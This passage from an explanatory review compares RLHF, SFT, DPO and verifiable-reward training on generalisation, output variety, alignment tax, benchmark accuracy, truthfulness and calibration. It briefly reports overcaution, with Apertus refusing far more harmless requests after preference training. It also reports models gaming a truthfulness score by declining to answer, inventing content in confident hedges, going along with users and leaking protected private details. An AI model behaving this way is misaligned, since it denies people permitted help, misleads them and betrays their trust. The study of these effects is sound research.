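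One task was summarising Reddit posts, with news articles as the unfamiliar test. It used the examples and human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. The other task was following instructions, for which Kirk and colleagues took ready-made models from AlpacaFarm, a public framework for testing methods that learn from feedback. Such methods, including RLHF, had already generally beaten SFT on AlpacaFarm's own test set. Kirk and colleagues added two less familiar sets of prompts. These were AlpacaEval, a mixture from public collections, and Sequential Instructions, a harder set whose prompts each contain several steps that build on one another. GPT-4 judged every answer against a reference answer.

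RLHF beat SFT on both summarization and instruction following, with familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Best-of-16 also beat SFT in every case. It did better than RLHF on summarization but worse on instruction following, so for summarization the reward model was enough to produce the gain without reinforcement learning.

A model that does better on new prompts may simply have been better on the old ones too, so testing whether RLHF *generalises* better means comparing how much each model's performance drops from old prompts to new. On news articles, the drop was about the same for all three methods. On AlpacaEval the drops were again equal, though in direct comparisons the win rates of RLHF and best-of-16 over SFT rose by about 3.5 percentage points. RLHF's performance dropped much less than the others' only on Sequential Instructions. The claim in the study's abstract that RLHF generalises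 better, particularly as prompts become less familiar, rests largely on this one test.

A small check with human judges gives another reason for caution. For 25 posts and 25 articles, two people and GPT-4 compared each model's summary with the human-written one. The model's summary won this often:

| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, judged by GPT-4 | 40% | 24% |
| SFT, judged by GPT-4 | 40% | 8% |
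| RLHF, judged by people | 48% | 30% |
| SFT, judged by people | 40% | 30% |

On news articles, GPT-4's judgements gave RLHF a threefold advantage, while people's judgements gave it none. GPT-4's result was six wins against two across only 25 articles, so the table can't rule out a real advantage. But the main results depend on GPT-4's judgements, and this is the only place where people checked them on these models.

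Kirk and colleagues also found that RLHF reduced variety. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much the wording and meaning differed. Summaries of the same post were much more alike with RLHF than with SFT. Summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, as if the model favored one style regardless of the post. Best-of-16 did not make summaries of different posts more alike on the same measures, so the reward model alone cannot explain that effect. A third measure, which counted contradictions between outputs, showed no meaningful difference.

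Strengthening the KL penalty should have helped, since it holds the model closer to its more varied starting point. Instead, it lowered both quality and variety. For a summary or a factual answer, the loss may not matter. It does for fiction, or for any method that samples many answers in the hope that one is good. (Later studies have traced the loss of variety in more detail.)

These models are small by today's standards. Kirk and colleagues found a similar ordering with the largest of five models from another family, but the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) still noted that the literature lacked a thorough comparison of RLHF and SFT across model sizes.

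### Is imitation only memorising?

By 2025, many researchers summed up the difference with the slogan "SFT memorises, reinforcement learning generalises". *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) disputes this with experiments on decision-making tasks. It attributes much of the apparent memorising to earlier training sets that kept the wording of the instructions fixed, which led models to rely on it. Varying the prompts removed this problem, and adding worked reasoning to the examples helped models generalise to harder versions of a task. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning.

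*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion mathematically. In its simplified model, a problem can have K kinds of answer, and both SFT and reinforcement learning do well on problems like those in training. On a new mix of problems, SFT is still nearly always right if every kind of answer needed made up at least 1/log K of its training data. This condition is demanding because the shares add up to 1, so if K is 1,000, at most six kinds can meet it. Reinforcement learning explores and ends up spread more evenly over the answers, which helps when the new problems need a kind that was rare in the training examples.

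Together, these results suggest that the advantage of reinforcement learning depends partly on what the examples leave out. Neither is about human preferences in chat, where nobody can list the kinds of answer in advance. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory for that setting. It proves a bound on RLHF's generalisation error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, so four times the data halves it. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the data cover the important ones. The theory helps explain why RLHF carries over to new prompts at all, but it does not compare RLHF with SFT.

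### The same comparisons, with and without reinforcement learning

DPO learns from the same human judgements as RLHF, so it is a closer comparison than SFT. In theory, reinforcement learning should have no advantage over DPO. The reward model can contain only information from the human comparisons, and probably loses some of it. Having it score new answers from the language model adds no new human preferences. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods produce the same model under ideal conditions, the main one being that the reward model and the language model can represent exactly the same set of preferences.

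In practice the routes lead to different places. Swamy and colleagues tested this on the Reddit summaries, using Pythia, a family of small open models. One version learned by ordinary DPO from the human comparisons. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, had the language model write 25 summaries of each post, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a new pair for DPO. Researchers call the first approach offline and the second online. Both versions began from the same SFT model, took the same number of training steps and used the same settings. (The online version was not PPO, but it has the features that matter here: a learned reward and fresh answers from the model in training.)

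With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher than the offline version's, and the gap was similar when the team used only a fraction of the human comparisons. Adding a round of online training to the offline DPO model improved it without any new human data. The model also improved on the mathematical objective that both methods try to optimise, so the gain did not just reflect GPT-4o's preferences.

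Swamy and colleagues then tried to rule out explanations for why online training does better. One is that it keeps the model closer to its starting point, but both versions had the same penalty for moving away. Another is that extra samples make it easier to search for a good model, even if they contain no new information. If so, more samples should help, but nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate.

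### Why judging can be easier than writing

The explanation that survived their tests starts from the fact that recognising a good answer is often simpler than producing one. It has three steps:

1. The reward model has to learn only what makes a finished answer good. If that is a fairly simple rule, a limited number of comparisons can teach it.
2. A language model has to choose each word before the rest of the answer exists. To choose well, it must in effect know how good all the possible continuations are. DPO tries to learn this directly from the comparisons.
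3. Reinforcement learning takes the simple rule and works out the complicated behaviour by trial. It therefore searches only among models that would be best under some simple rule, a much smaller set than all possible models.

A small example shows the difference between steps 1 and 2. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, all equally likely at the start, and β is 1. Two begin with "The" and have rewards of 2 and 0. Two begin with "A", each with a reward of 1. A judge needs only those four numbers. A writer needs to know how often to begin with "The", and the formula for the best model gives

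(exp(2) + exp(0)) / (exp(2) + exp(0) + 2 × exp(1)) = 0.61.

Even this first choice depends on all four rewards. A real summary requires a similar choice at every word, and the number of possible continuations is enormous.

Some evidence suggests that judging is simpler than writing. Reward models that scored a whole summary predicted held-out human choices better than models that built the score up word by word, as DPO does, even though both had the same underlying network and data. A reward model much smaller than the language model was also about as good at picking the best of n summaries as one the same size as the language model. If judging were as complicated as writing, the smaller model should have done worse.

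A more familiar explanation is that reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own mistakes. Imitating good examples doesn't teach a model to recover from errors, just as watching good drivers doesn't teach someone to recover from a skid. With reinforcement learning, the model gets feedback on the situations its own errors create. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this applies to ordinary text generation, because a model that has written a bad word cannot normally delete it. The feedback is also indirect, since it comes from a reward model trained on other models' summaries.

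One of their own results leaves some room for the idea, though. They replaced the human data with comparisons between the SFT model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. A round of online training from the SFT model then did only about as well as offline DPO. If online training usually led only because judging is easier, it should still have been ahead. So part of its usual lead may come from training the model on comparisons of its own answers instead of other models' answers. A further online round on top of DPO did still help, and easier judging can explain that.

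### When the advantage should vanish

If reinforcement learning helps because judging text is easier than writing it, it should stop helping when the two are equally hard. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways.

The first change was to make writing easier by asking for summaries of only two words, which left almost nothing to plan. A round of online training then improved the win rate by about one point at best.

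The other was to make judging harder by replacing preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that roughly counts how many words of a summary appear, in the same order, in a reference summary written by a person. To judge by this score, a model has to know the reference summary for every post, and a model that knows it can write it down. Online training brought no improvement. More offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the model had not already reached the maximum.

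The advantage should also disappear with unlimited human comparisons, because the data would then show directly what to write in every situation. The steady gap at every amount of data tested suggests that summarisation is far from that point. The theory predicts a larger advantage on tasks that need long-range planning, such as extended conversations or work by agents, but Swamy and colleagues did not test this.

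These results all come from small models on one task, summarizing Reddit posts. They are good evidence that reinforcement learning can extract more from a set of comparisons than DPO does, but the gain of 10 to 12 points doesn't show how large the gain would be in a modern chatbot.

### Whether the judge has to be a person

The argument about judging and writing applies to any judge, human or not, whose preferences are good and can be learned by a reward model. Language models' preferences are fairly good on average. In the LIMA study, pairs of crowd workers agreed on 82% of comparisons, with half credit when one of them called a tie, and GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers on 78%. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the human choices in the summarisation data, it was right 71.7% of the time on Reddit posts and 65.5% on news articles, about as often as the human raters agreed with one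 another.

Raters with similar average agreement can still make different mistakes. Disagreements among people partly cancel out over many raters, while one model's preferences skew its judgments in the same direction every time. This may have happened in the check on news summaries, where GPT-4 agreed with the people on about 73% of individual comparisons but gave RLHF a large lead that they did not.

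The LIMA study also compared its model with finished products. Claude, which Anthropic had trained by reinforcement learning from AI feedback, beat LIMA outright 54% of the time, and GPT-4, which was trained with RLHF, did so 57% of the time. The two companies' models differed in so many other ways that these similar results show only that a chatbot trained with AI feedback could be competitive in 2023.

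AI feedback also makes gains harder to measure. In the two-word experiment, GPT-4o wrote the summaries for comparison, ranked them, supplied the references and judged the final result. A model trained on those rankings could improve its win rate by learning GPT-4o's preferences, whether or not people share them. Nor does using an AI judge entirely remove human feedback, because GPT-4 was itself trained with RLHF, and a model that learns from its preferences learns indirectly from human raters.

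## Performance as accuracy on tests of knowledge, mathematics and code

When questions have known answers, researchers don't need human raters to test AWS's claim that RLHF makes a model "more accurate". They can give the model the same test before and after training and count the correct answers. They call a loss of accuracy caused by training on human preferences an alignment tax, and a gain an alignment bonus. Early studies found both. In newer open models, preference training still raises many test scores, but the preferences come from other models instead of people, and training with verifiable rewards accounts for much of the improvement in mathematics.

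### New abilities and easier access to old ones

A model's score can rise because it has learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or because it now reliably solves problems it could already solve with luck or the right prompt. Users benefit in both cases, but only the first is evidence that feedback makes a model more capable.

One way to tell them apart is few-shot testing, which puts a few worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot testing gives none). The examples show an untuned model what sort of answer the tester wants. If the trained model scores higher without examples but not with them, training taught it something that a few examples can also teach. That happened with the Yelp reviews, where text-davinci-003 beat its predecessor only when neither had examples.

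Another way is to let the model try repeatedly. Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts, a measure called pass@32. Training that raises its success rate to 80% adds 70 points to the single-attempt score but only about 3 to pass@32. A rise in pass@32 therefore suggests that the model now solves problems it hardly ever solved before. It can't prove that the model lacked the ability, because a problem it solved once in a thousand attempts would also usually go unsolved in 32. The method doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because 32 random guesses almost always include the right option.

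### InstructGPT's losses

Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, but RLHF lowered the model's scores on several public tests. Ouyang and colleagues found losses on SQuAD and DROP, where the model answers questions about a passage, on HellaSwag, where it picks the most likely continuation of a described scene, and on French-to-English translation. They worried that such losses would give people a reason to use models that are more capable but less inclined to do what users intend.

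Their remedy was to keep training the model on ordinary text during reinforcement learning. This added a term to the objective:

average reward − KL penalty + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text.

The new term is higher when the model still predicts ordinary text well, and γ sets its weight. Mixing in this text reduced the drops in performance on every dataset, and InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It still scored below GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Raters liked the models trained with the extra text about as much as those trained without it.

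Raising the KL penalty worked less well, probably because the penalty measures drift only on the customers' prompts used in training, while pretraining text covers far more of what the model has learned. A higher penalty cut the reward substantially and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD. Measuring the drift from GPT-3 instead of the SFT model made little difference.

### A bonus for larger models

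Anthropic reported a more favourable result in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). It trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on crowd workers' preferences and averaged their accuracy over seven tests, including school science questions, general knowledge and predicting the last word of a passage. RLHF severely reduced the small models' accuracy. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, it raised zero-shot accuracy and left few-shot accuracy unchanged. The large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

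The gain disappeared when the models were given worked examples, so RLHF seems to have made existing ability easier to access. The coding results are consistent with this explanation. When Anthropic applied RLHF based on ordinary conversation to models already fine-tuned on Python, the models' programming scores rose. Bai and colleagues presume that the models had become better at following instructions in general.

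OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compared the model before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of various exams. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. The prompts included worked examples, so RLHF could add little just by teaching the model the answer format. GPT-4's exam results are often cited as evidence for ChatGPT-style training, but its multiple-choice scores came almost entirely from the base model. OpenAI did not make the same comparison for written answers, because its method of collecting them favoured a model that follows instructions.

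### A tax that grows with the reward

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked the alignment tax during training. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on conversations with ChatGPT, then trained it further on Anthropic's preference data. They mostly used rejection sampling, which repeatedly fine-tunes the model on its own highest-scoring answers, and later checked the findings with PPO and DPO. As the reward rose, performance on translation and reading comprehension steadily declined. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell, so whether training appeared to improve or worsen them depended on when it stopped.

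The team tried early stopping, several penalties on changing the model, and other standard remedies for forgetting. All of them reduced the tax, and all of them gave up some reward. The best trade-off came from averaging the weights of the models from before and after preference training:

new weights = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after,

where α runs from 0 to 1. This requires no further training. It also beat replaying old pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, even when the replayed text was four times the size of the preference data. That text was still only about 0.01% of what the model had originally learned from, which may be why it protected so little.

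Lin and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model to argue that averaging works because the two networks rely on partly different features of the text, and the average can draw on both sets. This helps most where the old and new tasks need similar features. In language models, that should be in the lower layers, which represent things like word meanings, and averaging only those layers did improve both the reward and the test scores. Giving different parts of the network their own values of α improved the trade-off between the two further.

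### Why the early results disagree

Model size explains some of the disagreement. Larger networks forget less during fine-tuning, and Bai and colleagues expect this partly explains why their models kept their skills. They warn against drawing conclusions from small models alone, a warning that applies to Lin and colleagues' results from models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. But OpenAI also found an alignment tax, in a study whose largest model had 175 billion parameters.

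The results also depend on the baseline. Anthropic compared its RLHF models with base models, which often fail zero-shot tests because they don't recognise the task. Lin and colleagues compared theirs with a model that had already learned to follow instructions. That baseline already included any gain in ease of use, so the forgetting was easier to see.

Some of the alignment tax may also come from the scoring. Lin and colleagues graded reading comprehension by word overlap with a reference answer. If the reference is "1987", a model that replies "It opened in 1987" is correct but scores 0.4 out of 1, because three of its four words don't match. RLHF tends to make answers longer, which lowers this kind of score. In most of Anthropic's tests, the model chose among given options, so wordiness couldn't lower its score. Overlap scoring can't explain InstructGPT's loss on HellaSwag, though, because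 that test is also multiple-choice.

### What each stage adds in open models

Two open projects publish test scores for each stage of post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models from the Allen Institute for AI, which also made Tülu 3. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes models built by Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. The OLMo team applied DPO before reinforcement learning, and the Apertus team applied it after. The table gives scores in per cent for a large model from each project. The projects tested their models differently, so scores should be compared only within a column.

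| Test | OLMo 3.1 Instruct 32B: SFT → DPO → RL | Apertus 1.5 70B: SFT → RL → DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 79.0 → 81.9 → 80.9 | 75.1 → 72.0 → 77.2 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 41.3 → 47.9 → 48.6 | 32.8 → 32.1 → 31.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 69.0 → 82.1 → 84.0 | 72.4 → 75.2 → 66.7 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 | 38.0 → 45.8 → 52.8 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition) | 8.2 → 23.3 → 57.9 | not reported |
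| HumanEval (coding; OLMo used a stricter version) | 80.8 → 85.7 → 86.7 | 89.6 → 91.8 → 88.6 |
| AlpacaEval (chat, judged by a model) | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 | 22.6 → 25.9 → 59.4 |

DPO and reinforcement learning each improved mathematics scores in both OLMo and Apertus. Reinforcement learning added 35 points to OLMo's AIME score, more than twice what DPO had added. The two stages contributed about equally to Apertus's gain on MATH, but its reinforcement learning lasted only 180 steps. Chat scores rose mainly with DPO. Knowledge scores changed less. Preference training could still lower performance on some tests, as when Apertus lost 8.5 points on BIG-Bench Hard after DPO.

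The effect of SFT depends heavily on the examples. OLMo's Think version learned from long step-by-step reasoning written by stronger models, and scored 66.2% on AIME 2025 after SFT alone, higher than the Instruct version in the table scored after all three stages. The Think version also uses far more computation on each answer, which the Instruct version is designed to avoid.

The Apertus results also show why small gains need caution. DPO raised the 70B model's average by 5.9 points on the 37 benchmarks the team consulted during development, but by only 0.7 on six it had set aside. The two averages don't measure the same things, because the development set includes chat and tool use, which improved far more than the average. Two versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, allow a closer comparison. After DPO, the score on the original was essentially unchanged at 84.8%, while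 the score on GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected edition that the team had set aside, fell from 87.1% to 83.3%. Scores also depend on test settings. The finished 8B model scores 85.5% on HumanEval in the stage-by-stage results and 68.8% in the comparison with rival models.

These DPO gains came from training on pairs of answers that no person had judged. For Apertus, 24 models wrote answers to about 246,000 prompts, and a language model scored them for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. Each pair matched the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. The 70B model then trained on its own answers, which a second language model scored only for helpfulness. OLMo's Instruct version also used AI-judged pairs, along with pairs that needed no judge because one answer came from a strong model and the other from a weak one. Besides checking answers, OLMo's reinforcement learning used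 a language model to score responses to general chat prompts, which made up about 29% of the total.

These projects show that preference training can raise accuracy, but they do not show that human preferences would have had the same effect. The mixed results from 2022 and 2023 are still the most direct evidence on human preferences.

### Learning from a good answer and a bad one

In their work on OLMo Think, Ettinger and colleagues tested what preference training adds to imitation. They paired answers from Qwen3 32B, which averaged 83.2% on ten tests, with answers from Qwen3 0.6B, which averaged 35.1%. They then started from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that had already been through SFT and averaged 70.3%. Training it to imitate the better answers lowered its average to 64.5%. Training the same starting model with DPO to prefer those answers over the weaker ones raised its average to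 72.9%.

Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the better answers were no improvement on the examples the model had already imitated, so imitating them too did not improve the model. The model could still learn from the contrast with a much worse answer. DPO widens the gap between the two answers' probabilities relative to the starting model, so it can teach the model what separates sound reasoning from poor reasoning even if neither answer is a good one to copy. The pairs were also built so that one answer was much better, whereas a human rater would have to work out which of two long solutions to a hard problem was better.

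DPO also raised pass@k on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems for up to 32 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing hardly helps. The gain suggests that DPO did more than make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, although the two years include only 60 problems.

The team also trained the 7B model with and without DPO before reinforcement learning:

| Training | Average on ten tests | AIME 2025 |
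|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1% | 57.6% |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7% | 62.7% |
| SFT and reinforcement learning | 71.9% | 62.4% |
| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 74.1% | 64.2% |

On average, the gain from using DPO and reinforcement learning together is nearly the sum of their separate gains. On AIME it falls further short of that sum, which suggests that the two methods partly provide the same improvement. Each result comes from a single training run, and nobody measured how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. Repeating a test on the same model typically moves its score by between 0.2 and 1.5 points, depending on the test.

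### Why verifiable rewards took over

OLMo's checking program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one. The model attempts each problem several times, and training raises or lowers the probability of each attempt according to its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so training makes the correct attempts more likely, with a difference of 0.75 each, and the wrong ones less likely, with a difference of −0.25 each.

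With such a check, developers no longer need a learned model of what people like. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that JetBrains chose verifiable rewards over RLHF for its coding model because every training prompt had an unambiguous check, whereas errors in a reward model could have outweighed the useful signal. Checking also stays easy as problems get harder. A program can compare two final answers as easily for an olympiad problem as for a school exercise, while a human rater has to follow the argument.

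Developers can also train for longer when answers can be checked reliably. Ettinger and colleagues removed the KL penalty from reinforcement learning and saw no over-optimisation. When they extended the 32B Think model's training from 750 steps to 2,300, its AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5% to 78.1%. Its score on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, rose from 47.6% to 68.1%. Performance was still improving when they ran out of computing power.

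Verifiable rewards are of little use, however, if the model never succeeds. When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide to this kind of training, describes a model that was learning to use a search tool but wrote such malformed queries that every attempt failed. Some attempts succeeded only after a few hundred good examples had fixed the format, and the model could then learn from reinforcement learning.

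In a small pilot, *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter model. Fifteen steps of reinforcement learning raised the model's average reward from 0.311 to 0.314, while one pass of fine-tuning on example answers raised it to 0.785. Fifteen steps are too few for a fair test of reinforcement learning, but the result shows how quickly a model can learn a task by imitating good examples.

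Training on checkable answers can also make a model worse at other tasks. The 32B Think model's AlpacaEval score fell from 78.6% to 74.2% after reinforcement learning, and to 69.1% after the extended run. Its score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 37.0% to 31.9% and then 30.9%. In smaller experiments, training only on precise instructions lowered chat scores, and adding chat prompts scored by a language model prevented this.

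### What preference training is still used for

Many developers of reasoning models now skip preference training. *What Broke & Why* advises that preference training "shapes taste well and correctness poorly" and is often unnecessary when a program can check the answers. In the OLMo results, DPO gave reinforcement learning a better starting point, which suggests that this advice is too strong, at least when the preference pairs reflect real differences in reasoning.

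Other developers leave training on preferences until the end. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that the company Zyphra put through four stages of reinforcement learning. The first three dealt almost entirely with checkable mathematics, puzzles and code, and rewards for preferences and following instructions came afterwards. Zyphra wanted to get as much capability as possible from verifiable rewards before shaping the model's behaviour.

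Preference training also fixed a side effect of reinforcement learning on Apertus 70B, whose average chat reply had fallen from 367 tokens to 253. Training the model directly on its own answers with an AI judge produced short, brittle replies, so the team began with DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs, which raised the average to 495 tokens. The model's scores for following precise instructions changed by no more than a point, but the preference stages made it refuse far more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

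Training on preferences can work as well as training on automatic checks, even on a test scored by such checks. Xu and colleagues trained the 8B model from the same SFT starting point in several ways and tested it on IFEval, which automatically checks whether a reply obeys instructions about things like length and format. Reinforcement learning with such checks raised its score from 80.2% to 85.8%. DPO on the model's own fresh answers, judged by a language model only for helpfulness, raised it to 86.1%. DPO on a fixed set of other models' answers left it at 80.0%.

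## Performance as truthfulness and calibrated confidence

Researchers with an answer key can count a model's correct answers, but most people who ask a chatbot a question have only the reply to judge by. For them, it matters how often the model is right, how often its wrong answers look right, and whether its stated confidence is reliable. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. If readers accept 90 of its answers, they accept at least 20 errors. If the model gives its confidence as 70% each time, its confidence is well calibrated even though 30 answers are wrong. RLHF can improve some of these measures while worsening others, because raters reward answers that convince them.

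Ouyang and colleagues wanted InstructGPT to be helpful, honest, and harmless, but they had no way to measure honesty. They would have had to compare the model's statements with its beliefs, which nobody could read from the network. They instead measured truthfulness, which is whether the statements are true.

### Who reduced the inventions

Their first measure used closed-domain tasks, such as summarising an article, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. Raters marked whether each answer contained anything else. InstructGPT's answers did 21% of the time and GPT-3's did 41% of the time. The study shows the SFT model's rate only as a bar in a chart, but OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced the models, included a table with figures for all three. In the table below, the first two rows use OpenAI's figures and the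 others use the study's automatic scores for the largest models.

| | GPT-3 | SFT model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with invented content (all sizes) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Answers suitable for a customer assistant (all sizes) | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| True and informative on TruthfulQA | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |
| Toxicity when asked to be respectful (0 to 1) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
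| Toxicity with no such request | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity when asked to be biased | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

The SFT model invented content at a rate of 7.8%, less than half InstructGPT's rate. Imitating human-written answers had cut GPT-3's rate by about four-fifths, and RLHF then raised it again. The post gives InstructGPT's rate as 17.2% and the study gives it as 21%, and neither explains the difference, but both figures are well above the SFT model's. The drop from GPT-3's 41% to InstructGPT's 21% is real, but it is evidence for the whole training process and not for RLHF itself, which made the model worse on this measure.

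The instructions to raters may partly explain why InstructGPT made up more information than the SFT model. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness first while producing the training data, but reversed the priority for the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned from people who were not putting truth first. Length may also matter, since raters judged whole answers and a longer answer has more room for made-up information. Raters still preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model in 73% of comparisons overall, so people can clearly prefer a model that makes up more.

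This result appears to conflict with a popular theory of why language models make things up. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the work on PPO, argued in a 2023 talk at Berkeley that training them to imitate human answers teaches them to do this. A person who writes an example answer may use facts the model hasn't learned, so imitating the answer trains the model to state facts confidently whether or not it has learned them. Reinforcement learning could correct this by penalizing made-up facts. The closed-domain results don't refute him, because in those tasks the prompt supplies all the facts the writer needs. But they show that reinforcement learning on ordinary preferences doesn't automatically provide this correction.

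The toxicity results follow a similar pattern. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but in the automatic scores nearly all of the improvement came from SFT. Without that request, the advantage over GPT-3 disappeared. When asked to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT was far more toxic than GPT-3 because it was better at following instructions. Human raters judged the SFT model the least toxic of all, but its continuations also fitted the prompts worst, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that many were very short or broken. On two tests of social bias, InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3.

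### Twice as truthful, or slightly

TruthfulQA, the second measure of truthfulness, consists of 817 questions that invite answers based on popular misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. A model trained to continue internet text will often repeat these misconceptions. According to the introduction to Ouyang and colleagues' study, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. The results section, which relies on human judgements, calls the improvement "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT was an exception, doing slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

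The larger claim probably came from automatic scoring, in which specially trained language models mark the answers. OpenAI's post gives scores of 22.4% for GPT-3 and 41.3% for InstructGPT, nearly double. For the largest models with a question-and-answer prompt, the automatic score nearly tripled. The NeurIPS conference version of the study replaces the doubling claim with "more often". In its acknowledgements, Ouyang and colleagues thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, for pointing out that the automatic metrics had overstated the gains of the RLHF models.

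One possible reason is that InstructGPT often hedged, and hedged answers are hard to mark. If a question has a settled answer, a reply that nobody knows for certain sounds careful but is false. InstructGPT could also write nonsense in the same careful tone. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it wrote that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, and mentioned only at the end that no hard scientific evidence supports the theories. GPT-3's reply, about tasting the essence of enlightenment, was obvious nonsense.

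A model can also score well on truth by declining to answer, because "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. When the prompt told models to give that reply unless they were certain, automatic scoring rated 92.8% of the answers from one 6-billion-parameter RLHF model as true, but only 18.7% as both true and informative. For GPT-3 of the same size, the figures were 41.4% and 21.2%. RLHF had taught the model to decline, which raised its truth score but not its share of answers that were both true and informative.

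SFT barely improved the automatic scores on TruthfulQA, and nearly all of the gain came from RLHF. The reverse was true for invented content. But the automatic scores are known to err in favour of the RLHF models, so they are poor evidence of how much each stage contributed. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report describes a clearer improvement. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but it was much better after RLHF. Multiple choice removes the difficulty of marking hedged answers, though the report does not separate the effect of RLHF from that of the SFT before it.

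Truthfulness fell, however, in smaller models trained on public data. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained three Pythia models and Llama 7B on about 100,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected for its assistant. They used SFT on the preferred answers, then either PPO or DPO. Accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average, mostly because of SFT. This seems to be a relative fall, so a model that had been right 40% of the time would drop to 30%.

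The difference is most likely due to the examples. OpenAI's contractors wrote good answers from scratch. In Anthropic's data, a model wrote both answers and a person picked the better one, which may still have been false, and a model trained to imitate that answer also learns its faults. Li and colleagues found direct evidence of this for toxicity. Their detector flagged 5.7% of the preferred answers as highly toxic, against 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT on the preferred answers slightly raised the models' toxicity, and training on the contrast between preferred and rejected answers then lowered it, with no clear net effect.

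Their other results also varied by topic. The models became better at recognising immoral actions, missing 38% to 40% of them after training compared with 57% before. But they also agreed with stereotyped statements more than 80% of the time, up from less than 40%, and revealed more of the private details that users had asked them to protect. Li and colleagues suggest that training on helpfulness made the models more likely to go along with whatever the user said. The largest model they tested had about 7 billion parameters, and they expect larger ones to behave similarly.

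### Knowing how likely one is to be right

To test calibration, researchers group a model's answers by confidence and plot the share of correct answers in each group against the confidence level. A perfectly calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal. The expected calibration error is the curve's average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

Imagine three models that each answer 100 questions and get 75 right:

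| Model | Confidence | Right at that confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on 50 questions, 90% on the other 50 | 30 of 50, 45 of 50 | 0 |
| B | 95% on all 100 | 75 of 100 | 0.20 |
| C | 75% on all 100 | 75 of 100 | 0 |

All three are equally accurate, but B's user will trust it too much. A and C are both perfectly calibrated, but A is more useful because its user knows which answers to double-check. Calibration is therefore useful only if confidence also varies from question to question.

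OpenAI's GPT-4 report plots two such curves for part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using the probability the model assigns to each lettered option as its confidence. The base model's curve lies almost on the diagonal, with a calibration error of 0.007. After post-training the error was 0.074, so the typical gap between confidence and accuracy had grown from under one percentage point to about seven. The model's probabilities became a worse guide to whether its answers were right, even though its average exam score barely changed over the same training.

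The formula for the ideal RLHF model gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a base model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and on questions like this one A is right 70% of the time. If the reward model scores A one point higher and β is 0.5, training raises A's probability to

0.7 × exp(2) / (0.7 × exp(2) + 0.3) = 0.945.

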